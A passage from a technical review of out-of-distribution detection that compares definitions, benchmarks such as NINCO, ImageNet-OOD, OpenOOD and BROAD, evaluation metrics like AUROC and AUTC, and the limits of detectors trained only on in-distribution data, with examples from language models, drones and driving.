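This makes claims about OOD inputs more precise, but the old problems remain. A density threshold for text still needs a justification, someone has to decide which stages matter, and nobody outside the developer can check the condition when the data are secret. Wang and colleagues accept this and say that a practical system needs only usable signs that the model is handling an input badly, which moves the criterion towards model failure. Their examples of OOD inputs also include exact multiplication of very long numbers, where the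 difficulty seems to reflect a limit on what the model can compute more than where the input came from.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, look inside the model instead. They first trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so they could be fairly sure that text with typos was OOD. The model read single characters, which meant that a typo could not also change how the text was split into tokens.

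They then trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Typos increased the number of active features, by nearly 30% over clean text when every word contained a typo. Their OOD score combines unusual feature activity with the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the model's activity.

The researchers also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano.

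The drop is real, but these models' training data almost certainly included many typos, so the drop doesn't show that the questions were OOD in the sense that holds for the small model. The autoencoder for Llama was trained on Llama's activity during a million chat conversations, so a high score could mean that an input is unlike Llama's training data, or only that it is unlike those conversations.

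"Out-of-distribution" is even harder to define for longer interactions. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists new tools, new laws, longer contexts and changes in who judges the output as possible shifts for a language model. It also notes that in an interactive system, the model's own behaviour affects which inputs come next. There may then be no fixed test distribution to compare with the training data.

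### Judging the whole robot

Robotics has the same feedback problem, and there it has physical consequences. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* notes that researchers have no generally agreed precise definition of OOD data and often leave their own implicit. It separates distributional shift, which concerns whole sources of data, from functional uncertainty, which concerns where a particular model's individual predictions can be trusted. These correspond roughly to the distribution-gap and failure-based definitions. The paper argues that roboticists should also ask how an input affects the whole system.

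Its main example is a delivery drone. A collision is unlikely if the drone's vision model misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, but missing a nearby tree is much more dangerous. Both are errors by the same model, so the failure-based definition treats them alike. A system-level monitor would also use the drone's speed, its distance from the object and its other sensors.

A rainy flight can also differ sharply from a shuffled training set, even if each of its images would look ordinary there. Images from one flight usually share the same light and weather, so the model's errors are seldom independent. Suppose the drone can avoid an obstacle unless its vision model misses it in five images in a row. If the model misses one image in ten, independently each time, the probability of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000. At night, the model might miss nine images in ten, which would raise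 the probability to 59%.

A drone can also cause a shift by its own actions. If engineers collect training data on slow, cautious flights, the learned models may fail when the drone flies aggressively. A drone in the air must also act after the shift is flagged, and landing is a poor response above a busy road.

### Familiar objects in a misleading combination

A system can fail even when its vision model makes no mistake. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, describe Tesla cars that reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck and to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The lights were real traffic lights, and the detections were arguably correct. The researchers call such cases semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of things that are each in-distribution. Despite the name, they are not semantic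 shift, because they involve no new class.

When the class-based definition is applied to each object, nothing in these scenes is out-of-distribution. The scenes can still be out-of-distribution under the literal distribution-gap definition, because a truck carrying traffic lights is rare among whole road scenes. But a detector that measures distance in a network's features may miss what makes the combination strange.

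Elhafsi and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. Twice a second, their monitor turned the camera image into a list of objects with short descriptions, such as "on a billboard". A language model then judged whether anything in the list could confuse the car. They compared the monitor with a Mahalanobis detector and SCOD, which estimates the uncertainty of the car's object detector. Some drives also contained strange objects in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat.

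| Monitor | Billboard stop signs caught | Traffic lights on trucks caught | Strange objects caught | Ordinary observations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 68% |
| Language model, given correct descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 95% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% | 47% | 67% | 95% |

The last column comes from drives without anomalies, where the language model raised many more false alarms, so the comparison is uneven. The counting rule also helps every monitor, because a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. In the drives with anomalies, the language model wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary observations. A monitor that flagged 12% of observations at random would catch 47% of anomalies that stayed in view for five observations. The language model caught 92% overall, and correct descriptions raised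 that rate while reducing false alarms.

The language model caught only 9% of the object detector's own mistakes, while SCOD caught 80%. Their false alarm rates on correct cases were similar, at 42% and 46%. A car would need both kinds of monitor because they detect different problems.

In another experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls, sometimes with a distracting object on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that people considered confusing, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. But the arm also failed about 30% of the time with no distracting object present, sometimes reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table. Those scenes would look normal to a person, and the arm had trained on the same task.

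## How the definition changes a detector's test score

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 images for a classifier: 600 ordinary photographs of known classes, 200 sketches of known classes and 200 photographs of new classes. The classifier correctly labels 540 of the ordinary photographs and 120 of the sketches. Detector A flags all 200 sketches and 100 of the new-class photographs, 300 images in total.

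Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Both depend on which images the definition counts as OOD.

| Definition | OOD images in the pool | OOD images flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based | 200 new-class | 100 | 100/300 = 33% | 100/200 = 50% |
| Distribution-gap | 200 sketches + 200 new-class = 400 | 200 + 100 = 300 | 300/300 = 100% | 300/400 = 75% |
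| Failure-based | 60 misclassified photographs + 80 misclassified sketches + 200 new-class = 340 | 80 + 100 = 180 | 180/300 = 60% | 180/340 = 53% |

The definition can also change which detector scores higher. Suppose detector B flags 160 new-class photographs, no sketches, and 40 ordinary photographs that the classifier got right. Its precision is 80% under every definition, but its recall is 80% under the class-based definition, 40% under the distribution-gap definition and 47% under the failure-based definition. B scores higher than A on both measures under the class-based definition and lower on both under the distribution-gap definition. Under the failure-based definition, B has higher precision but lower recall.

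The score also depends on the mix of images in the pool. With 20 sketches instead of 200, A would flag 120 images, and its class-based precision would rise from 33% to 83% although the detector hadn't changed.

For AUROC, what matters is the mix within the ID images and within the OOD images. If a share $w$ of the ID images are photographs and the rest are sketches, then

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{photo}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{sketch}}$$

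where $A_{\text{photo}}$ is the AUROC for photographs against the OOD images and $A_{\text{sketch}}$ is the AUROC for sketches against the same images. Several surprising benchmark results come down to this formula.

### Known classes in the OOD set

Most benchmarks use a second dataset as their OOD data. Ahmed and Courville warned that a detector can then score well by telling the two datasets apart. If the second dataset happens to be sharper, a detector that only measures sharpness can reach an AUROC near 1 and still miss every wolf photographed with the same camera as the dogs. This detector works by the distribution-gap definition, but by the class-based definition its high score only reflects an incidental difference between the datasets.

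A second dataset may also contain known classes, as the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues showed, and this limits the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose a share $c$ of the "OOD" images show known classes, and the detector scores them like any other ID images. It ranks these images correctly against ID images half the time and the remaining OOD images every time, so its AUROC is $1 - c/2$. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of the images that show known classes, so the detector's FPR@95 is $0.95c$. The table applies these formulas to the shares from the audit.

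| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | Images with known classes | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR@95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |

CombOOD has a near-OOD score of 0.952. If that is the plain average over SSB-hard and NINCO, CombOOD must have scored at least 0.904 on SSB-hard, well above the limit of 0.79. Unless the benchmark's copy of SSB-hard has far fewer images with known objects than the audited copy, CombOOD must be flagging many such images. It may be scoring the main object and not the background, which is defensible, or it may be responding to something unrelated to class.

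Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer before and after removing images with known objects from the test sets. On Species, FPR@95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the falls were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and hidden part of the Mahalanobis score's advantage. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed mistakes on Species were images that contained a known object.

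Their replacement, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers checked every image by eye, with a classifier's five best guesses on the screen to help them remember the 1,000 ID classes. They removed any image with a known object even partly visible, any doubtful case, and any image that didn't show its own class, such as photographs of animal tracks. Of the eleven detection methods they tested on NINCO with many networks, few consistently improved on MSP.

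NINCO solves the contamination problem, but its images were still collected separately from ImageNet's. Most of its classes come from iNaturalist, and others come from websites such as Flickr and from collections of food or nursing-home photographs. A detector could therefore score well by identifying which images don't come from ImageNet.

### A test set from the same source

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to remove that cue. All its images come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so the new classes should differ little in style.

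After excluding classes with ambiguous places in the WordNet hierarchy, the researchers had 5,074 candidates. Checking each against all 1,000 ID classes would have taken over five million comparisons, so they compared each ID class only with its "sisters", the classes directly under the same parent. For "microwave", these include "oven" and "coffee maker". This left 2,874 candidates in 13,831 pairs, which the researchers checked using example images. They picked 1,000 classes and later cut these to 637. The selection took 20 hours, and removing mislabelled images took another six. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images of things as varied as fried eggs and capacitors. It has no animals or plants because the researchers excluded everything under "organism".

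They then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For comparison, they also used OpenImage-O, which contains new classes too but comes from a different collection. Among the detectors, Energy combines all the logits into one number, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH-B removes many features before scoring. ViM adjusts the logits according to how far an image's features are from the main directions of the training features. The table gives average AUROCs.

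| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.550 |

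On OpenImage-O, ViM and ASH-B lead MSP by 4.3 and 5.5 points, respectively. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM has no lead over MSP, and ASH-B is slightly behind MSP. The best detector on ImageNet-OOD, Max-Cosine, leads MSP by only 0.9 points.

This is probably because the newer detectors respond to style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the images on which each detector differed most from MSP and found that ViM tended to flag images that look like textures, while ASH-B tended to flag images that look like text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both. The researchers also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. ViM had scored the original photograph as more typical than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but it scored the zoomed version as more typical than only 61.6% of them. MSP still scored the zoomed version as more typical than 95.3%.

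The researchers also compared restyled images of known classes (ImageNet-R) with images of new classes (ImageNet-OOD) at similar distances from the training data. ViM, Energy and ReAct were significantly better at flagging the restyled known classes than the new ones, while for MSP the difference was not significant. But the distances came from a self-supervised network, and such networks often become insensitive to some changes of style, so two sets at equal distance by this measure may still differ in how unusual they look.

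The researchers also tried the detectors on networks with random, untrained parameters. They argued that nothing is ID for such a network, so a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The detectors did on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged heavily blurred images as OOD and rated very noisy images, and often restyled ones, as more typical than ordinary photographs.

This is good evidence that ImageNet-OOD lacks the crude cues that make other test sets easy to detect, but weaker evidence against the detectors. An untrained network with random weights produces different numbers for blurred and sharp images, so its scores can differ between them. That doesn't show how much a trained network's score relies on the same cue.

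### Where a lead can come from

The last column of the table uses the failure-based definition, so misclassified ImageNet images count as OOD along with all of ImageNet-OOD. MSP performs best, as earlier studies of failure detection had found. The maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but loses by 2.8 points at finding failures, even though new-class images are OOD in both tests.

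Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky explain this by splitting the ID images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.

| AUROC for | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ID against new classes | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| Misclassified ID against new classes | 0.547 | 0.618 | 0.624 |
| Correct ID against misclassified ID | 0.864 | 0.777 | 0.762 |

Suppose the classifier gets 76% of the ID images right. The AUROC for new classes is then $0.76 \times 0.869 + 0.24 \times 0.547 = 0.792$ for MSP and $0.76 \times 0.863 + 0.24 \times 0.618 = 0.804$ for the maximum logit. The maximum logit does slightly worse on the correctly classified images, so its whole lead comes from scoring the misclassified ones as more typical. This helps a biologist collecting new species, because fewer misidentified known species are flagged as new, but it makes a safety monitor miss more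 of the classifier's errors.

With each detector's threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejected 18% of the ImageNet photographs that the classifier got right, and ViM rejected 22%. Among correctly classified restyled images, MSP rejected 42% and ViM rejected 69%. Among correctly classified corrupted images, MSP rejected 54% and ViM rejected 85%.

These results don't rule out a detector that beats MSP at finding new classes. The tests covered only convolutional networks and detectors that need fairly little compute, with settings from their original papers, and the dataset has no living things. But anyone who claims that a detector finds new classes better than MSP now has to show that it still does so when the images come from the same source.

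### Benchmarks that fix the target differently

ImageNet-OOD keeps style nearly constant. Other benchmarks include changes of style on purpose but disagree about whether a detector should flag them.

*OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), tests detectors in two settings. In the standard setting, a detector must separate ordinary in-distribution images from images of new classes. The full-spectrum setting also counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues report that every method they tested performed much worse in this setting.

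The formula for a mixed ID side helps explain why. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, ViM and MSP both had an AUROC of 0.798 with ordinary photographs as ID. With sketches of known classes as ID and the same new-class images as OOD, MSP scored 0.464 and ViM 0.318. Both therefore usually ranked a sketch as more OOD than a new-class photograph. If half the ID images are sketches, the AUROC is $(0.798 + 0.464)/2 = 0.631$ for MSP and $(0.798 + 0.318)/2 = 0.558$ for ViM, a lead of about seven points for MSP.

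The benchmark's formal definition doesn't quite match its full-spectrum setting. Zhang and colleagues call one distribution of inputs and labels OOD relative to another if nearly all of it falls in a region where the other has almost no probability, which is closer to the distribution-gap definition than the class-based one. Taken literally, this makes sketches of dogs OOD whenever the training distribution never produces sketches. The full-spectrum setting follows the class-based definition and counts them as ID because "dog" is in the label set.

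*OpenOOD v1.5* also sorts its ImageNet test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well detectors do on them. Near-OOD sets are therefore harder for ImageNet detectors partly because of how the paper sorts them. For CIFAR, it sorts the test sets by content instead.

BROAD, the benchmark in *Expecting The Unexpected*, takes nearly the opposite view of altered images. It contains twelve datasets in five groups, and a detector should flag all of them:

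- **New classes:** three sets, including iNaturalist and OpenImage-O.
- **Attacks:** ImageNet images altered in two ways to fool a classifier.
- **Synthetic images:** pictures of ImageNet classes from two image generators.
- **Corruptions:** blur, noise, snow and brightness, each at full strength.
- **Multiple labels:** 2,000 everyday photographs in which at least two known classes fill much of the frame.

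Only the new classes would be OOD by the class-based definition. The failure-based definition would exclude many of the attacked images, because the model still classifies them correctly. A Vision Transformer was right on 77.1% of the images after an attack designed for a different network, compared with 85.3% before it, yet BROAD's main test counts all the attacked images as OOD. The detectors ranked similarly in a separate test of how well they detect only errors, so for attacks and corruptions, the choice between detecting all altered images and detecting only errors mattered less than one might expect.

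The choice of group mattered much more. These are AUROCs for a Vision Transformer with five of the detectors. The Mahalanobis score appears twice, once for the last layer and once averaged over all layers.

| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
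| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 | 0.738 |
| Combination of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 | 0.844 |

The Mahalanobis score over all layers is excellent on corruptions but far worse than guessing on photographs with several known objects, which it tends to rank as more typical than ordinary ImageNet photographs. The combination models how the eight scores normally vary together, so it can also flag an image whose scores are each ordinary but form an unusual pattern. It has the best average, although it is not the best on new classes, attacks or corruptions. That average gives each group equal weight, which suits a user who expects all five problems equally often. For a user who never faces attacks, an average that leaves out that column is more suitable.

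Wang, Vaze and Han treat semantic and covariate shift as separate axes and report a score for each. They define semantic shift as a change in the attributes that determine an image's label, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and covariate shift as a change in the other attributes, such as the background. A self-driving car trained on daytime data might need one detector for unknown kinds of vehicle and another for nightfall, when objects are familiar but the classifier's accuracy may drop.

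On ImageNet and a set of bird photographs, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.779 for covariate shift, compared with 0.755 for MSP. For semantic shift, both scored 0.807. These results fit those on ImageNet-OOD, although the tests used different new classes. The maximum logit's 2.4-point advantage on covariate shift would raise its score on BROAD but lower it on a full-spectrum test, because the two differ on whether a detector should flag covariate shift.

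Testing each kind of shift separately also revealed a weakness in Outlier Exposure, a training method that had looked close to perfect. It trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on extra images from outside the label set. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it raised MSP's average AUROC from 0.934 to 0.986 on the six OOD datasets. At ImageNet scale, with the maximum logit as the score, average AUROC for semantic shift fell from 0.841 without extra images to 0.808 with scenes from Places and 0.711 with a large set of web photographs. Wang, Vaze and Han found that the method did better the closer the extra images were to the test set's OOD images. The near-perfect CIFAR scores therefore partly reflect how closely the extra training images matched the OOD images in the test.

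### What AUROC hides

AUROC also doesn't measure whether the classifier's answers are right. Wang, Vaze and Han therefore propose outlier-aware accuracy, the share of images that the whole system handles correctly. An accepted image counts as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly, and a flagged OOD or covariate-shifted image counts if the classifier would have misclassified it.

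In the pool of 1,000 images, detector A accepts 540 correctly classified photographs and flags 80 misclassified sketches and 100 new-class images, so its outlier-aware accuracy is 72%. Detector B accepts 500 correctly classified photographs and 120 correctly classified sketches, and flags 160 new-class images, which gives 78%. Flagging nothing gives 66%. In the paper's own tests, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over many thresholds was 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for Energy. The differences are tiny, but the order is the reverse of the one for covariate-shift detection.

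Reporting one AUROC per OOD set also leaves out the choice of threshold, and a deployed detector needs a single threshold for all inputs. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows the effect with two detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN is a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters each input, and SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of CIFAR-10.

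| Detector | OOD set | AUROC | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 0.899 | 50.9% |
| SNGP | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| SNGP | House numbers | 0.991 | 5.0% |

At this threshold, ODIN misses half the house numbers despite an AUROC of 0.899. A threshold chosen for house numbers would reduce that to 18.5%, but it would also flag 18.5% of the ID images. Choosing it would require knowing in advance that the detector would encounter house numbers.

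FPR@95 also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Some papers use ID images, as the definition at the start does. Others, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, use OOD images, so FPR@95 becomes the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. In the earlier example with 20 ID photographs and five OOD ones, FPR@95 was 20% with one pair of weak ID scores and 100% with the other. With OOD images as positive, the detector must catch all five OOD photographs to reach 95%, and it flags both weak ID photographs in the process, so FPR@95 is 10% in each case.

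Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. A detector that gives every ID image 0.49 and every OOD image 0.51 has a perfect AUROC, but a threshold slightly too high or too low ruins it. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, where higher means more OOD, they average two areas, one under the curve of false alarms against the threshold and the other under the curve of misses. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the curve of misses equals one minus the mean OOD score, so the measure simplifies to

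$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar{s}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{s}_{\text{OOD}}}{2}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a mean score and a lower AUTC is better.

AUTC can favor a detector that makes more mistakes. The detector with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 separates ID from OOD images perfectly, but its AUTC is 0.49. Another detector might give 0 to 90% of ID images and 1 to the other 10%, and do the reverse for OOD images. It is wrong about one image in ten, yet its AUTC is 0.10, which is much better because lower values are better. Stretching the first detector's scores to 0 and 1 would lower its AUTC to 0 without changing any of its decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes AUTC. The metric can help reveal a fragile threshold, but it's a poor way to rank detectors whose scores are on different scales. Reporting misses and false alarms at one threshold, fixed before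 testing, is simpler and closer to what a user needs.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Cleaner test sets have since come into wider use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. Fi-ImageNet-1k (2026) goes further by taking its 655 images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ran the largest recent comparison here, in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested 22 detection scores on four small and medium ID datasets with two networks, the convolutional VGG-13 and a Vision Transformer. For OOD detection, they compared OOD images only with ID images that the classifier got right, and they separately tested how well the scores detect misclassified ID images. A detector therefore can't raise its OOD test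 score by rating misclassified ID images as typical, which is how the maximum logit gained its lead on ImageNet-OOD.

No score was best in every case. Scores based on softmax probabilities, including MSP, were best at finding misclassified ID images on both networks. On VGG-13, Energy and the maximum logit did best on OOD data close to the ID data, while scores that use the geometry of the features did best on more distant data. On the transformer, the leading scores for OOD data mostly measured the error in reconstructing an image's features from a few main directions.

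Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP to measure how close each OOD dataset was to the training data, then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far groups. A dataset of house-number images was mid for the CIFAR datasets but far for Tiny-ImageNet. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detection scores tied for best on far-OOD data when the mid and far groups were merged. With three groups, one score was clearly best on the mid sets and two others were best on the far sets.

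The best detector also depends on how the network was trained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same ImageNet network, each trained differently, and found that no detector was best for all of them. They also cite two results from medical imaging that seem to conflict. In one, no score beat MSP across all sources of failure. In the other, an OOD detection benchmark called OpenMIBOOD, feature-based scores did better. The two studies used different data, but that is what we would expect if MSP is better at finding errors and feature-based scores are better at finding unfamiliar images.

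### What a test has to state

Testers running a class-based test have to state the label set and the rule for images with several objects. They should also report how they checked the OOD set for known classes, whether its images come from the same source as the ID images, and whether the ID set includes restyled or corrupted images.

For a distribution-gap test, the tester has to name the two datasets, describe what changed between them, and say whether the detector judges single images or batches. If OOD means "far", the tester also has to state the distance measure, the space in which it applies, and the cut-off.

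A failure-based test has to specify the exact model and what counts as a correct answer. It should also report the share of new-class images and the model's accuracy on each kind of known-class image.

Under any definition, readers need to know the mix of images, which side counts as positive, and what data the tester used to set the threshold. A report can give much of this information in a few counts. In the pool of 1,000 images, detector A flagged 0 of 540 correctly classified photographs, 0 of 60 misclassified photographs, 120 of 120 correctly classified sketches, 80 of 80 misclassified sketches, and 100 of 200 new-class images. From these five counts, a reader can calculate precision and recall under all three definitions and recalculate them for a different mix.

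## What a detector trained on known data can and cannot catch

Most of the detectors in these tests learn only from ID data, using the output or features of a classifier trained without examples of what the detector should find. Li and colleagues argue that such detectors can't reliably find new classes and call the approach "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

They argue that a classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it need not learn anything else about them. A new class may differ from the known classes only in ways the classifier hasn't learned. The classifier can then give the new class the same probabilities and features as a known class, and no score computed from them will distinguish the two.

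A small example makes this precise. Suppose two measurements describe every animal, muzzle length $u$ and paw size $v$. Cats have $u$ from $N(-2,1)$ and dogs have $u$ from $N(2,1)$, while paw size comes from $N(0,1)$ for both. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the best possible classifier uses

$$p(\text{dog} \mid u,v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}}$$

The classifier doesn't use paw size because it doesn't help to separate cats from dogs, and it is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose wolves have the muzzles of dogs but much larger paws, with paw size $v$ drawn from $N(4,1)$. MSP depends only on the muzzle measurement $u$, so wolves get the same distribution of scores as dogs and the AUROC is 0.5. A detector that used paw size alone would reach 0.998.

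An ideal classifier can therefore miss a new class completely. We need experiments to tell whether real networks do the same, because training doesn't force a network to discard information it doesn't need.

### Dogs among cats and trucks

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of the test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained to separate automobiles from trucks labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

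The argument is easier to support with networks that have so few classes. When cats are the only animals a network is trained on, it can recognise them by features that most furry animals share. An ImageNet classifier has to tell apart many more classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

Even so, large classifiers make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet-1K as ID data and three OOD sets (ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist). At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. The "striped" texture class was especially hard because the networks were as confident about its images as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, so scores based on their output did about as well as guessing.

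MSP also fails by flagging valid ID images. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, a classifier can reasonably give each label a probability of 0.5. Li and colleagues used labels from human annotators to find ImageNet photographs that show several known classes. The networks' confidence was much lower on these than on other ID images, and the AUROC for telling them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Under the failure-based definition, some of these flags are useful because the classifier may have named the wrong object. They are all false alarms under the class-based definition, since every image shows a known class.

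One result from text is weaker evidence of detector failure than it seems. MSP, used with a language model trained on Multi-NLI, accepted 95.6% of the sentence pairs in SNLI. Multi-NLI labels each pair by whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Li and colleagues count the result as a failure because SNLI's sentences come from a different source, image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so all of its pairs are ID by class, and a detector that accepts about 95% of them is working correctly under the class-based definition.

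### Missing information or too much of it

A feature-based detector can fail because the features contain no information about the new class, or because the detector cannot identify which features matter. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. They treat its AUROC as a ceiling for all feature-based detectors, because ordinary detectors don't have such OOD examples.

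Even with the largest DINOv2 model, this ceiling was below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, so the classifier wrongly ranked more than one in 20 pairs of an ID and an OOD image. This error rate is for pairs, not individual images.

The linear classifier's performance isn't a strict ceiling, because a nonlinear detector can sometimes beat it. For example, if the ID values of a feature cluster around 0 and the OOD values around −5 and 5, a linear classifier does no better than guessing, while distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly. In practice, though, the Mahalanobis score usually performed much worse than the linear classifier.

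Irrelevant features explain much of this gap. In the wolf example, if the network keeps muzzle length and paw size and the Mahalanobis score uses only these two features, its AUROC is about 0.99. Adding 98 independent measurements on which wolves and dogs don't differ lowers the AUROC to about 0.77, because the ordinary variation in those measurements largely hides the difference in paw size.

This helps to explain why the Mahalanobis score improved when Li and colleagues kept only the directions that were useful for a particular OOD set. In vision transformers trained on ImageNet, this closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier. Therefore, even without being trained to detect new classes, these networks had learned features that contained much of the information needed to do so, but the detector had no way to find it.

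Training data can help a little in choosing which feature directions to ignore, but they don't identify the best ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the main directions in which the training features vary, without using any OOD images. For convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, though not enough to put it among the best detectors.

Another remedy is to combine the two kinds of score. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to MSP after putting both on a common scale. This helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A combination can't help when the network gives a new class the same features and confidence as a known one.

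### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure, which did worse at ImageNet scale than on CIFAR-10, adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the target. The image $x'$ comes from an extra set of outliers, $u$ gives every known class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outlier loss. With two classes, this loss is 1.97 if the network assigns them probabilities of 98% and 2%, and 0.69 if it assigns 50% to each. Training therefore pushes the network towards even probabilities on outliers.

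Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using outliers drawn from other classes of photographs. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the OOD sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so different from the outliers. This fits Wang, Vaze and Han's finding that the method works best when the outliers resemble the OOD test images.

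The method also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images, and by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of known classes, including photographs from other collections and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Training the network to make uncertain predictions on many unfamiliar images made it worse at classifying unfamiliar images of known classes.

Whether to use outlier exposure depends on which images the system will encounter. Suppose 10,000 images include 3,000 restyled images of known classes and 100 images of new classes. If outlier exposure lowers accuracy on the restyled images by 10 percentage points, it causes 300 extra errors, while better detection can catch at most 100 new-class images. For a safety monitor, outlier exposure is worthwhile only if the monitor also flags most of the extra errors. A biologist who receives only clean photographs and wants to find new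 species might accept the lower accuracy on restyled images.

Adding an "other" class is a more direct solution because it lets the classifier reject inputs that fit none of the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class because they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines. The method depends on training outliers that represent later inputs, and nobody can list everything a car might encounter on a public road.

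### Several models instead of one

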